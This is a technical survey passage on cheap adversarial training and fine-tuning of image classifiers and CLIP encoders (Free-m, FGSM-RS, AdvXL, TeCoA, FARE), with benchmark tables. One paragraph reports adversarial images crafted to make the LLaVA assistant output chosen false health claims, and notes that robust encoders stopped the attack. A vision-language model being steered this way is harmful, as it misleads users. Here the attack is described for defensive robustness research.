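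## Cheap methods on ImageNet and larger datasets

Researchers developed most low-compute adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, and ImageNet differs from it in ways that affect the computation required and the stability of training. ImageNet networks usually take much larger images, cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, so shrinking the images can save as much computation as removing attack steps. The usual perturbation budgets are also smaller, at 2/255 or 4/255, which makes a single attack step more reliable.

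### The first results on one workstation

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues used Free-m to train a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet in under 50 hours, on one workstation with four P100 GPUs. As far as they knew, nobody had previously trained an ImageNet network to be robust against untargeted attacks. Under 100 steps of PGD with perturbations of up to 2/255, the Free-4 network was 43.4% accurate, while an ordinary network was 0.04% accurate. Clean accuracy fell from 76.0% to 64.4%.

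The best m was 4, smaller than on CIFAR-10. Free-4 was the most robust at every perturbation budget from 2/255 to 7/255. Free-2 scored 36.3% under attack, and Free-8 scored 40.0% with a clean accuracy of only 58.1%. The shorter schedule may explain why a smaller m worked better. Free-4 made 92 passes per image, and with the same number of passes, Free-8 would go through the dataset only 11 or 12 times, compared with 25 times on CIFAR-10.

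At 4/255, Shafahi and colleagues also trained the network with PGD-2, which reached 36.3% robust and 64.1% clean accuracy in about 174 hours. Free-4 reached only 31.8% and 60.2%, but it took about 50 hours, or 29% of the time. A 152-layer network trained with Free-4 reached 36.0% robust and 64.4% clean accuracy, about the same as the smaller network trained with PGD-2. Its training was also shorter, at about 120 hours, but a larger network needs more computation for every prediction.

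Wong and colleagues then trained the same 50-layer architecture with FGSM-RS on four RTX 2080 Ti cards and reran Free-4 on the same machine. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Robust accuracy is measured under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training | Budget | Clean | Robust | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-4 | 2/255 | 64.4 | 43.3 | 52.2 |
| FGSM-RS | 2/255 | 60.9 | 43.4 | 12.1 |
| Free-4 | 4/255 | 60.4 | 31.1 | 52.2 |
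| FGSM-RS | 4/255 | 55.5 | 30.2 | 12.1 |

FGSM-RS was about as robust as Free-4 but 3.5 to 5 points less accurate on clean images. Part of its speed advantage came from mixed-precision arithmetic, which only FGSM-RS used. With mixed precision, Free-4 takes 38.8 hours, so FGSM-RS was 3.2 times as fast. That is close to the ratio of passes, 92 for Free-4 to 30 for FGSM-RS.

Wong and colleagues did not train a PGD network on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues did, using PGD-2, and their network's robust accuracy at 4/255 was about six points higher than that of Wong and colleagues' FGSM-RS network. Its training took 14 times as long, but it used older GPUs and a longer schedule.

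### Training on smaller images first

The FGSM-RS runs used progressive resizing, which Wong and colleagues took from the fastest DAWNBench entries. Training starts with large minibatches of small images, then uses smaller minibatches as the images get larger. The first six epochs used images resized to 160 pixels, the next six used 352 pixels, and the last three used the entire image. An epoch took about 20 minutes in the first phase, 53 in the second and 96 in the third.

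Fifteen epochs at the speed of the last phase would have taken 24 hours, so resizing halved the training time. A pass still took about 24 minutes on average in the FGSM-RS run, compared with 25 in the Free-4 run, because the slow final phase offset the time saved in the first. FGSM-RS was therefore faster than Free-4 because it made fewer passes, while resizing let it finish training on large images without taking longer per pass on average than Free-4.

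### Collapse at ImageNet budgets

Catastrophic overfitting is less of a problem at these budgets. A later experiment used the same 50-layer architecture and three-phase schedule, with one run per setting. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.1 | 30.6 | 20.6 |
| FGSM-RS | 41.1 | 27.8 | 0.1 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 41.4 | 30.5 | 20.3 |

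At budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, no method collapsed, so GradAlign brought no benefit. Gradient alignment fell slowly, without the sharp drop that accompanies a collapse on CIFAR-10. The small budgets may be enough to explain the lack of collapse, since plain FGSM is also stable on CIFAR-10 up to 6/255. Training for only 15 epochs may also help.

The result at 6/255 is harder to explain. FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs while plain FGSM stayed robust, whereas on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM collapses at smaller budgets than FGSM-RS. The collapsed network's clean accuracy was also only 36.6%, compared with 51.5% for plain FGSM. Collapsed CIFAR-10 networks usually stay accurate on clean images. This was a single run, so the failure could be due to chance, but it shows that FGSM-RS needs to be checked for collapse on ImageNet too.

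### How many attack steps later networks used

In 2018, Xie and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks against a 30-step attack, but by 2023 the leading networks were trained with at most three steps. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists 18 networks from other groups, all trained to resist perturbations of 4/255. Seven were trained with one attack step, one with two and ten with three.

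The seven single-step networks came from only two papers. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) contributed five, which divide an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. The recipe raises the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training, uses weak data augmentation and applies a large weight decay. The paper's largest network scored 47.6% under AutoAttack, close to the 48.1% and 48.9% of two large networks trained with three steps.

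That robustness does not seem to come from gradient masking. AutoAttack's two gradient-based attacks failed on 2,345 of 5,000 test images. FAB then succeeded on one of these, and Square Attack, which does not use gradients, succeeded on none.

Singh and colleagues trained with two steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adapts its step size, and measured how much other choices matter. The table shows results for one small network, a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) whose first layer they replaced with two overlapping convolutions. Robust accuracy is in per cent under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the passes count only adversarial training.

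| Training | Steps | Epochs | Passes per image | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, weak augmentation | 2 | 50 | 150 | 37.6 |
| Weights from ordinary training | 2 | 50 | 150 | 42.2 |
| The same, with heavy augmentation | 2 | 50 | 150 | 47.5 |
| The same, with one step | 1 | 50 | 100 | 46.4 |
| Longer training | 2 | 300 | 900 | 49.5 |
| Longer training, with three steps | 3 | 300 | 1,200 | 50.2 |

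Better initial weights and heavier augmentation added 9.9 points without extra attack steps. A second attack step added 1.1 points but required 50% more computation and lowered clean accuracy from 71.0% to 69.1%. A third added 0.7 points on this network and 0.14 points on a network three times the size. Singh and colleagues concluded that two steps are a good compromise, but someone with limited computation would lose little by using one.

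The two changes depend on each other. Training a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights failed. Ordinary pretraining also sometimes requires extra compute. Anyone can download normally trained weights for a standard ConvNeXt, but the version with the altered first layer needed another 100 epochs of ordinary training, which increases the 150 passes of the short runs by two thirds.

Other differences in the training recipe can matter more than the number of steps. Among the 50-layer residual networks on the list, one trained with a single step scored 35.5%, while one trained with three steps scored 33.2%.

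Free-m does not appear to have become standard for training the most robust ImageNet networks. The 36 networks that Awad and colleagues trained with Free-4 scored between 20.2% and 40.8% under PGD-20 at 2/255. The largest, a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, scored 36.6%. Singh and colleagues' small ConvNeXt, with 29 million parameters, scored 50.2% under a stronger attack at 4/255. Awad and colleagues used the loss on clean validation images to decide when to stop training their convolutional networks. This loss would not have revealed a collapse in robustness, but the PGD-20 scores show that none had occurred.

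### Low-resolution pretraining at web scale

The largest reductions in compute since 2020 have come from using smaller images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, introduced AdvXL, which splits training into a long stage that uses little compute per image and a short stage that uses more. By default, the first stage uses images of 112 × 112 pixels and one attack step, and the second uses 224 × 224 pixels and three steps.

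A vision transformer's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches, so a pass at 112 pixels needs about a quarter of the computation of one at 224. The table shows how the choices affected a mid-sized transformer on ImageNet, with 200 epochs of pretraining and 20 of fine-tuning. It gives the passes per image in both stages, measured in passes at 224 pixels, and the percentage accuracy at 4/255.

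| Pretraining | Fine-tuning at 224 pixels | Full-size passes | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, 1 step | 3 steps | 480 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| 160 pixels, 1 step | 3 steps | 280 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| 112 pixels, 1 step | 3 steps | 180 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| 112 pixels, 3 steps | 3 steps | 280 | 71.8 | 52.5 |
| 112 pixels, 1 step | 2 steps | 160 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| 112 pixels, 1 step | 1 step | 140 | 75.0 | 50.6 |
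| 112 pixels, 1 step | none | 100 | 68.5 | 39.3 |

During pretraining, three attack steps gave the same robust accuracy as one and lower clean accuracy, whereas using the same 280 passes on larger images improved both. Extra steps helped more during fine-tuning, where going from one to two added 1.7 points and a third added only 0.2. At low resolution, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy by 13 points.

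Wang and colleagues also tried discarding patches from full-size images. Removing a random 75% of the patches took about as much compute per pass as halving the width and height, but robust accuracy was 46.5%, six points lower than with the smaller images. Keeping one large block of patches gave 49.3%. They suggest that a smaller image preserves more information because every part of the scene remains visible.

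Training on smaller images than the network will see in use may even help. Singh and colleagues trained only at 224 pixels, yet their networks were most robust when tested at 256 or 288. The robust accuracy of their best two-step network rose from 56.1% at 224 pixels to 57.3% at 256. This is surprising, because a larger image gives the attacker more pixel values to change within the same budget. The benefit shrank at larger budgets, and at 8/255, robustness was lower at 288 pixels than at 224.

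AdvXL's cheap first stage made it possible to use far more data. Its largest dataset, DataComp-1B, has about 1.3 billion images from the web with captions instead of class labels. For these, Wang and colleagues used a text encoder from a CLIP-style model, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The encoder turns each caption into a vector t, the network in training turns each attacked image into a vector v, and the loss over a minibatch of n pairs is

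$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{\,t_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,t_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\,v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right)$$

where τ is a learned scale. The loss is low when each image's vector is closer to its own caption than to the others in the minibatch, and each caption is closest to its own image. The inner attack changes the images to raise this loss. The text encoder stays frozen, so only the image network learns.

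The code repository for AdvXL, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, lists the training schedule of the two largest networks. They trained on 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. Their attack steps are listed as "2/3", presumably two in pretraining and three afterwards, which would be one more pretraining step than the default.

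On that reading, the whole run comes to about 2.4 billion full-size passes. Using 224 pixels and three steps throughout would have taken about 20.7 billion, nearly nine times as many. Most of the saving comes from the smaller images, since a pass at 84 pixels takes about a seventh of the computation, while dropping one of three attack steps saves only a quarter. Singh and colleagues' most robust network took 250 epochs with three steps on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, or about 1.3 billion full-size passes. AdvXL used a thousand times as many distinct images but less than twice as many passes. Each of its passes took far more computation, however, because its network was more than ten times as large.

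The larger of the two networks, with about a billion parameters, scored 83.9% on clean ImageNet images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. The smaller network scored 69.8%. Data, network size and schedule changed together, so these scores don't measure what the cheap schedule contributed to robustness.

The same approach has spread to models that combine images and text. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, from scratch on web-scale data instead of adapting an existing one. They report that ΔCLIP was about 20% more robust on ImageNet than the best earlier models of its kind. They then built it into a model that answers questions about images and adversarially trained that model too. Robustness improved by about 30% on image captioning and 20% on visual question answering.

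### Reused gradients for ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but attacked images can also serve as data augmentation. AdvProp, a 2020 method, trains a network on each clean image and an attacked copy of it. The clean and attacked images go through separate batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using their mean and spread over the minibatch. The aim is to improve accuracy on clean and naturally degraded images, not resistance to attacks.

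With a K-step attack, AdvProp takes K + 2 passes per image: one for the clean image, K for the attack and one for the attacked copy. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) found that a 50-layer residual network reached 77.0% on ImageNet with five attack steps and 77.5% with one, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. The single-step version still took three times as much computation as ordinary training. When they shortened it to use the same amount, accuracy fell to 73.9%.

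Fast AdvProp attacks only a share p of the images and uses the rest clean, which brings the passes per image to

$$(1-p)+p\,(K+1)=1+pK$$

With p = 0.2 and K = 1, each epoch takes 1.2 times the compute of an ordinary one, so cutting the schedule from 105 epochs to 87 brings total compute back to that of ordinary training. As in Free-m, the attack pass also produces a weight gradient, so the network learns from the noisy starting images without extra computation.

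Reusing that gradient directly made training unstable. Attacks normally run a network in test mode, where batch normalisation uses averages collected over many minibatches, while training uses the statistics of the current minibatch. Combining gradients from the two modes produced invalid losses. Mei and colleagues switched the attack to the current minibatch's statistics, which stopped the failures but introduced a form of label leaking. The attack and the weight update now used the same images, and the shared statistics carried information from one to the other. Training accuracy was higher on attacked images (88.0%) than on clean ones (73.3%). Shuffling the attacked images between GPUs before the second pass stopped the leaking and raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%.

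Mei and colleagues corrected two remaining imbalances in the gradients. Each attacked image contributed two weight gradients and each clean image contributed one, so they halved the weight of each gradient from the attacked images. The separate normalisation layers also received gradients from only 80% or 20% of the images, while the shared layers received them from all, so they rescaled the gradients to compensate. Fast AdvProp scored 76.5% with both corrections and 76.2% without them, which was no better than ordinary training.

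The 0.3-point gain is small, and a 101-layer network did not improve at all. The benefit is clearer on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the test images, the error score of a 152-layer network fell from 52.3 to 49.8. Mei and colleagues also trained an object detector on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Its average precision stayed at 35.8% on clean images and rose from 17.6% to 19.0% on corrupted ones.

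## Cheap adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained models

Even the low-compute methods for ImageNet take dozens of passes over more than a million images. Most developers want a robust network for a smaller dataset of their own, and they can start from a pretrained network. Adversarial fine-tuning continues training that network on adversarial examples, usually for far fewer epochs than adversarial training from scratch.

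Adversarial fine-tuning can greatly reduce computation. Singh and colleagues' longest ImageNet recipe takes 1,200 passes per image. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, gave a pretrained image network substantial robustness with two epochs of PGD-10 on ImageNet, or 22 passes per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation used in the network's original training.

The attack still makes fine-tuning several times slower. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a set of object photographs. On one A100 GPU, this took 2.3 hours without an attack and 13.5 hours with PGD-7. Single-step attacks could therefore save a lot of time in fine-tuning too, if training stays stable.

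### Ordinary and robust starting points

Nearly all pretrained networks available for download have no adversarial robustness. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six such networks on five small datasets for 50 epochs, using a seven-step attack. With a constant perturbation budget, many runs barely learned the new task. Raising the budget gradually prevented most of these failures.

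The table shows their results for a ConvNeXt at 4/255, giving the percentage clean accuracy and then the percentage accuracy under a ten-step attack. Aircraft and Cars are harder than Caltech256 because they contain many similar-looking models of aeroplane and car.

| Starting network | Budget during training | Aircraft | Cars | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Constant | 7.6 / 4.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 | 83.3 / 61.5 |
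| Ordinary | Rising | 78.4 / 38.0 | 88.9 / 57.7 | 89.4 / 61.5 |
| Robust | Constant | 78.3 / 62.0 | 86.1 / 68.4 | 85.2 / 67.1 |
| Robust | Rising | 80.2 / 49.7 | 88.4 / 63.9 | 87.9 / 66.9 |

The failures came from delayed learning. Without an attack, a Swin transformer began to learn each new dataset in the first epoch. With a constant attack budget of 4/255, its validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256 and epoch 25 on Cars, and until after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays came with lower final accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the attack distorts useful features before the network can adapt them to the new task.

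Their schedule therefore begins with ordinary fine-tuning. At epoch t, the budget is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\[2pt] \varepsilon\,\dfrac{t-12}{25} & 12\le t<37\\[4pt] \varepsilon & t\ge 37\end{cases}$$

The gradual rise matters because jumping from zero to the full budget usually made accuracy fall permanently to its starting value. The schedule also saves some computation if the program skips the attack in the first 12 epochs, since the run then takes 12 + 38 × 8 = 316 passes per image instead of 400.

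Starting from a robust network still gave the best robust accuracy in the table, 6 to 24 points higher than starting from an ordinary network and fine-tuning it with a rising budget. Training the robust network took far more computation than the fine-tuning, but many users can share that network. When fine-tuning started from a robust network, the rising budget raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

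But robust pretraining is not always necessary. A ConvNeXt pretrained on web images and captions, without any attacks, reached 74.1% robust accuracy on Cars with the rising budget, compared with 68.4% for the robust ConvNeXt in the table. On Aircraft, the robust network did better, reaching 62.0% compared with 50.7% for the web-trained one.

### Fine-tuning with FGSM

Zhao and Bagchi asked whether plain FGSM could replace PGD-7 when fine-tuning robust pretrained networks. Their two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255 by other researchers. They fine-tuned both models for 40 epochs on Caltech256 and Stanford Dogs, and mostly for 20 epochs on Oxford Flowers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

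The researchers also varied which weights they trained. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while linear probing changes only the final classification layer. BitFit trains that layer and the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its outputs. The adapter method inserts small new layers into the network and trains them with the final layer. The last three are called parameter-efficient methods because they leave most of the network frozen.

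The table gives the Swin transformer's robust accuracy (%) under PGD-10 at 8/255. The first number in each pair is for PGD-7 training and the second is for FGSM training.

| Weights trained | Caltech256 | Dogs | Flowers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.2 / 50.1 | 24.5 / 23.8 | 48.4 / 47.4 | 60.1 / 57.6 | 36.2 / 35.7 |
| Final layer | 53.4 / 52.2 | 34.2 / 33.4 | 41.6 / 40.4 | 35.2 / 32.5 | 24.8 / 23.4 |
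| Biases | 57.4 / 55.5 | 37.2 / 35.9 | 49.7 / 48.8 | 52.7 / 52.3 | 35.3 / 33.0 |
| Adapters | 57.8 / 56.9 | 36.8 / 35.0 | 49.9 / 48.7 | 58.9 / 56.2 | 36.9 / 34.6 |

On average, FGSM lost 1.4 points of robust accuracy, gained 1.2 points of clean accuracy and took a quarter of the time. ViT-B/16 lost 1.9 points of robust accuracy, while the Swin transformer lost only 0.4 points at 4/255.

The choice of which weights to train mattered more than the choice of attack. On Caltech256, FGSM with adapters was 6.6 points more robust than full fine-tuning with PGD-7. Training only the final layer worked well on Dogs, where the images come from ImageNet and the network already had suitable features, but badly on the CIFAR datasets.

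These scores are each run's best on the test images, so they could hide a later collapse. Zhao and Bagchi's training curves for Caltech256 show no collapse at 8/255 with any of the four ways of tuning. They also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images from each of Dogs and Flowers. Averaged over the four ways of tuning, FGSM trailed PGD-7 by 0.5 points or less at both budgets, so its robustness on these datasets does not come from gradient masking.

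Plain FGSM did not collapse at 8/255, so remedies for collapse were unnecessary. On Caltech256, plain FGSM and FGSM with GradAlign both averaged 53.7%, and FGSM-RS averaged 53.3%. GradAlign took 51% longer.

FGSM also worked in a two-stage method called robust linear initialization, which adversarially trains the final layer first and then fine-tunes the whole network. On Dogs at 4/255, using FGSM in both stages gave 64.6% robust accuracy in 182 minutes, the same accuracy as using PGD-7 in both, which took 749 minutes. But training only the final layer with FGSM reached 69.0% in 69 minutes, so the second stage reduced robust accuracy. At 8/255, the two-stage method was 2 points better than training only the final layer, but training only the biases was slightly better than both and took about half as long as the two-stage method.

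### Why training fewer weights barely shortens the attack

Parameter-efficient methods save memory because they don't store gradients or optimiser state for frozen weights. They reduce training time much less, because each attack step still has to backpropagate through every layer, including the frozen ones, to reach the pixels.

PGD-7 takes six more attack steps than FGSM, so dividing the difference in training time by six gives the time one attack step adds to a whole run. The table shows this calculation, in minutes, for the Swin transformer on Caltech256, using Zhao and Bagchi's timings.

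| Weights trained | PGD-7 total | FGSM total | One attack step | Rest of FGSM run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 810 | 231 | 96 | 135 |
| Adapters | 796 | 198 | 100 | 99 |
| Biases | 779 | 200 | 97 | 103 |
| Final layer | 719 | 140 | 97 | 43 |

An attack step takes almost the same time in every row. The last column gives the time for the weight updates, which for full fine-tuning and linear probing matches the time Zhao and Bagchi measured without any attack. Training only the final layer cuts the update time by two thirds, but it cuts the total time by just 11% with PGD-7 and 40% with FGSM. Freezing most of the weights therefore saves much time only when the attack is short.

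Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, has the same limitation. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction from two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while a correction of rank r = 4 has 6,144, about 1% as many. The image gradient still has to pass through both W₀ and the correction.

Prompt tuning goes further and changes none of the model's weights. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024) introduced a version that learns a better text prompt for models that classify images by comparing them with text. This leaves very few parameters to train, but each attack on an image still requires full passes through the image network.

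### Where FGSM fine-tuning still collapses

Zhao and Bagchi raised the budget on Caltech256 until training failed. The table lists the lowest budget at which they saw catastrophic overfitting with FGSM. It also gives the best robust accuracy, in per cent, with PGD-7 and FGSM, in that order.

| Weights trained | FGSM collapses from | At 16/255 | At 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12/255 | 34.5 / 24.5 | 2.9 / 9.1 |
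| Adapters | 16/255 | 37.1 / 26.9 | 25.7 / 5.9 |
| Biases | 24/255 | 35.4 / 24.1 | 23.7 / 9.1 |
| Final layer | No collapse up to 32/255 | 31.1 / 27.2 | 17.8 / 11.9 |

A stable run can still give poor robustness. At 16/255, FGSM training of only the biases did not collapse, but it trailed PGD-7 by 11 points, as much as in the two rows where training collapsed. Zhao and Bagchi attribute such gaps to the attack. As the budget grew, FGSM perturbations pointed in increasingly different directions from those of PGD-7 and raised the loss less.

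They attribute the stability to the frozen weights, which limit how far the network's features can change and so keep it away from the distorted solutions that fool FGSM. The table supports this explanation, since collapse came later with more restrictive methods. The explanation also fits what researchers know about how collapse happens, because a network that can change only its final layer cannot develop a new noise-sensitive filter in its early layers.

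But full fine-tuning freezes no weights, and it was also stable at 8/255. Zhao and Bagchi credit the robust starting weights for this, but they never ran FGSM from ordinary weights to check. Their comparison with training from scratch used a ResNet-50, which did collapse on Caltech256 at 8/255, but it is a convolutional network, so the difference could come partly from the architecture. They avoided training a transformer from scratch because it learned too slowly, reaching only about 26% training accuracy after 40 epochs on CIFAR-10.

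Training length may also matter. The CIFAR runs lasted 20 epochs, and plain FGSM training from scratch on CIFAR-10 often doesn't collapse until around epoch 20. The 40-epoch runs on Caltech256 and Dogs are better evidence of stability. Stability at 4/255 is less surprising, because plain FGSM training of an ImageNet network from scratch is also stable at that perturbation size. Fine-tuning the same Swin transformer with FGSM from both ordinary and robust weights would show how much the starting weights contribute.

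### CLIP, TeCoA and FARE

Developers of systems that combine images and text usually start from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP's image encoder φ and text encoder ψ turn images and texts into comparable vectors, called embeddings. The model can therefore classify images into categories it never trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a text t_k for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class with the highest score:

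$$f_k(x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 0.0% ImageNet accuracy for a small version of CLIP under attacks with perturbations of size 1/255, and for a larger version at 2/255.

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, which adversarially fine-tunes the image encoder using the texts of the training classes. For an attacked image z with true class y, the loss is

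$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}}$$

apart from a constant that scales the scores. The attack pushes the image away from its own label text and towards the others, and the encoder learns to resist. Mao and colleagues reported an average gain of over 31 points in robust accuracy on ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. They also tried training a visual prompt instead of the encoder's weights, and found that fine-tuning worked better when the loss used text.

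Schlarmann and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in TeCoA. It protects only the match with ImageNet's class names, so the embeddings may change in ways that harm other classes. It also doesn't constrain the embedding's length, because cosine similarity depends only on direction, but language models that take CLIP embeddings as input use the length too.

Their alternative, FARE, needs no labels or texts. It keeps the embedding of every attacked image close to the embedding that the original encoder gives the clean one:

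$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

If this loss is small, the scores for any text also stay close to the original CLIP's. Each update takes one extra forward pass through the original encoder, which adds little to the 11 full passes of PGD-10.

Schlarmann and colleagues used each method to train a large vision transformer, ViT-L/14, for two epochs on ImageNet with PGD-10. They tested the models on 1,000 images each from ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using the first two attacks in AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

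| Encoder | ImageNet clean | ImageNet at 4/255 | Zero-shot clean | Zero-shot at 2/255 | Zero-shot at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

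TeCoA did better on ImageNet, whose labels it had used in training. On the other datasets, FARE kept about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA. Training at 4/255 still lowered clean accuracy by 12 points for FARE and 19 for TeCoA.

FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA in zero-shot robustness at 4/255 comes almost entirely from one dataset, PCAM. It has two classes of tissue images, and every encoder scored about 50% on the clean images, no better than guessing. Under attack, FARE scored 50.2% and TeCoA 44.0%. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%.

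Running the other two attacks in AutoAttack could lower all these scores slightly. It probably wouldn't change the conclusions, since those attacks rarely find errors that the first two miss unless a network masks its gradients.

FARE's main practical advantage is that developers can swap its encoder into an existing system. Schlarmann and colleagues put it into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest. They tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, such as false health claims, using 25 images for each and 10,000 attack steps at 4/255. The attack always succeeded with the original encoder and never with TeCoA or FARE encoders trained at 4/255. On clean images, LLaVA's captions scored 102.4 on a standard measure of caption quality with FARE, compared with 88.3 with TeCoA and 115.5 with the original encoder.

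### Later methods for CLIP

Newer methods mostly try to lose less clean accuracy and make robustness carry over to unseen classes. Several do this by keeping the fine-tuned network close to the original. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced PMG-AFT in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. It trains the new model to match the original's predictions as well as the labels. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits the drift of each image's embedding separately, based on how the original text encoder responds near it.

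Other methods improve the text that guides the attack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaces simple class names with detailed captions. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that an image attacked with the usual cosine score may no longer fool CLIP when richer class descriptions replace the simple ones. An encoder trained on such images therefore learns to resist too narrow an attack. Training on attacks based on richer descriptions improved zero-shot robustness across 16 datasets.

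*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes the problem to fine-tuning on a classification dataset, and instead uses images with captions, as in CLIP's original training. According to Hugging Face's *AdvFLYP* page, the released encoders were trained on one million image-text pairs. That is slightly fewer images than ImageNet has and 0.25% of CLIP's 400 million, so the method doesn't need a web-scale training run.

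The gains are modest when the methods share a set-up. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared its own method, CARE, with TeCoA, PMG-AFT and another text-guided method, using PGD-10 at 4/255. On unseen datasets, CARE had the highest robust accuracy, 25.6% against 24.0% for PMG-AFT, and the text-guided methods' clean accuracy dropped by over 8%. On ImageNet, the text-guided methods were slightly more robust. Averaged over all the datasets, the four methods' robust accuracies were within half a point of one another. A stronger attack such as AutoAttack could easily change the ranking of such close methods.

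### Fewer attack steps on CLIP

TeCoA's original recipe used two attack steps for ten epochs at 1/255, or 30 passes per image. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained it with ten steps for two epochs, or 22 passes. ImageNet accuracy at 1/255 rose from 35.8% to 53.2%, while zero-shot robust accuracy stayed at 38.2%. Other training settings may also have differed, so the improvement does not show that ten steps are necessary. Schlarmann and colleagues chose ten because they thought a short run might need a stronger attack, and they did not report results with fewer steps.

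Replacing PGD-10 with FGSM would cut two epochs from 22 passes per image to four. TeCoA's loss has a useful gradient at the clean image, so FGSM can attack it directly. FARE is more awkward. At the start of fine-tuning, the new encoder is identical to the original, so the loss at the clean image is zero, and so is its gradient. For a small perturbation δ,

$$\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2\approx\|J\delta\|_2^2$$

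where J is the matrix that describes how the embedding responds to small pixel changes. The loss consists entirely of the curvature that FGSM ignores. A single-step version of FARE would need a random start η, which gives a gradient of 2JᵀJη, and even then the step would depend heavily on the noise.

Zhao and Bagchi's results may not carry over to CLIP either, because their networks were already robust before fine-tuning and CLIP is not.

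*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvCLIP-LoRA, which is close to single-step training. In its basic form, it takes two passes to add one gradient step to the perturbation from the previous minibatch and then update the LoRA matrices. The step uses the gradient averaged over the minibatch, so all the images share one perturbation, as in the simplest version of FGSM-UAP.

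The experiments varied τ, presumably the number of attack steps per weight update. With 16 training images per ImageNet class, raising τ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy under PGD from 30.2% to 57.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 72.0% to 67.0%. If τ does count attack steps, training with one step achieved just over half the PGD accuracy of training with ten.

The robust scores are probably too high, though. Under the same PGD attack, CLIP with ordinary LoRA training kept 5.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 31.1% on Caltech, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' attacks reduced undefended CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to zero. At τ = 10, the ImageNet model also scored higher under PGD (57.6%) than under FGSM (54.7%), which suggests that PGD got stuck, unless the two attacks had different settings.
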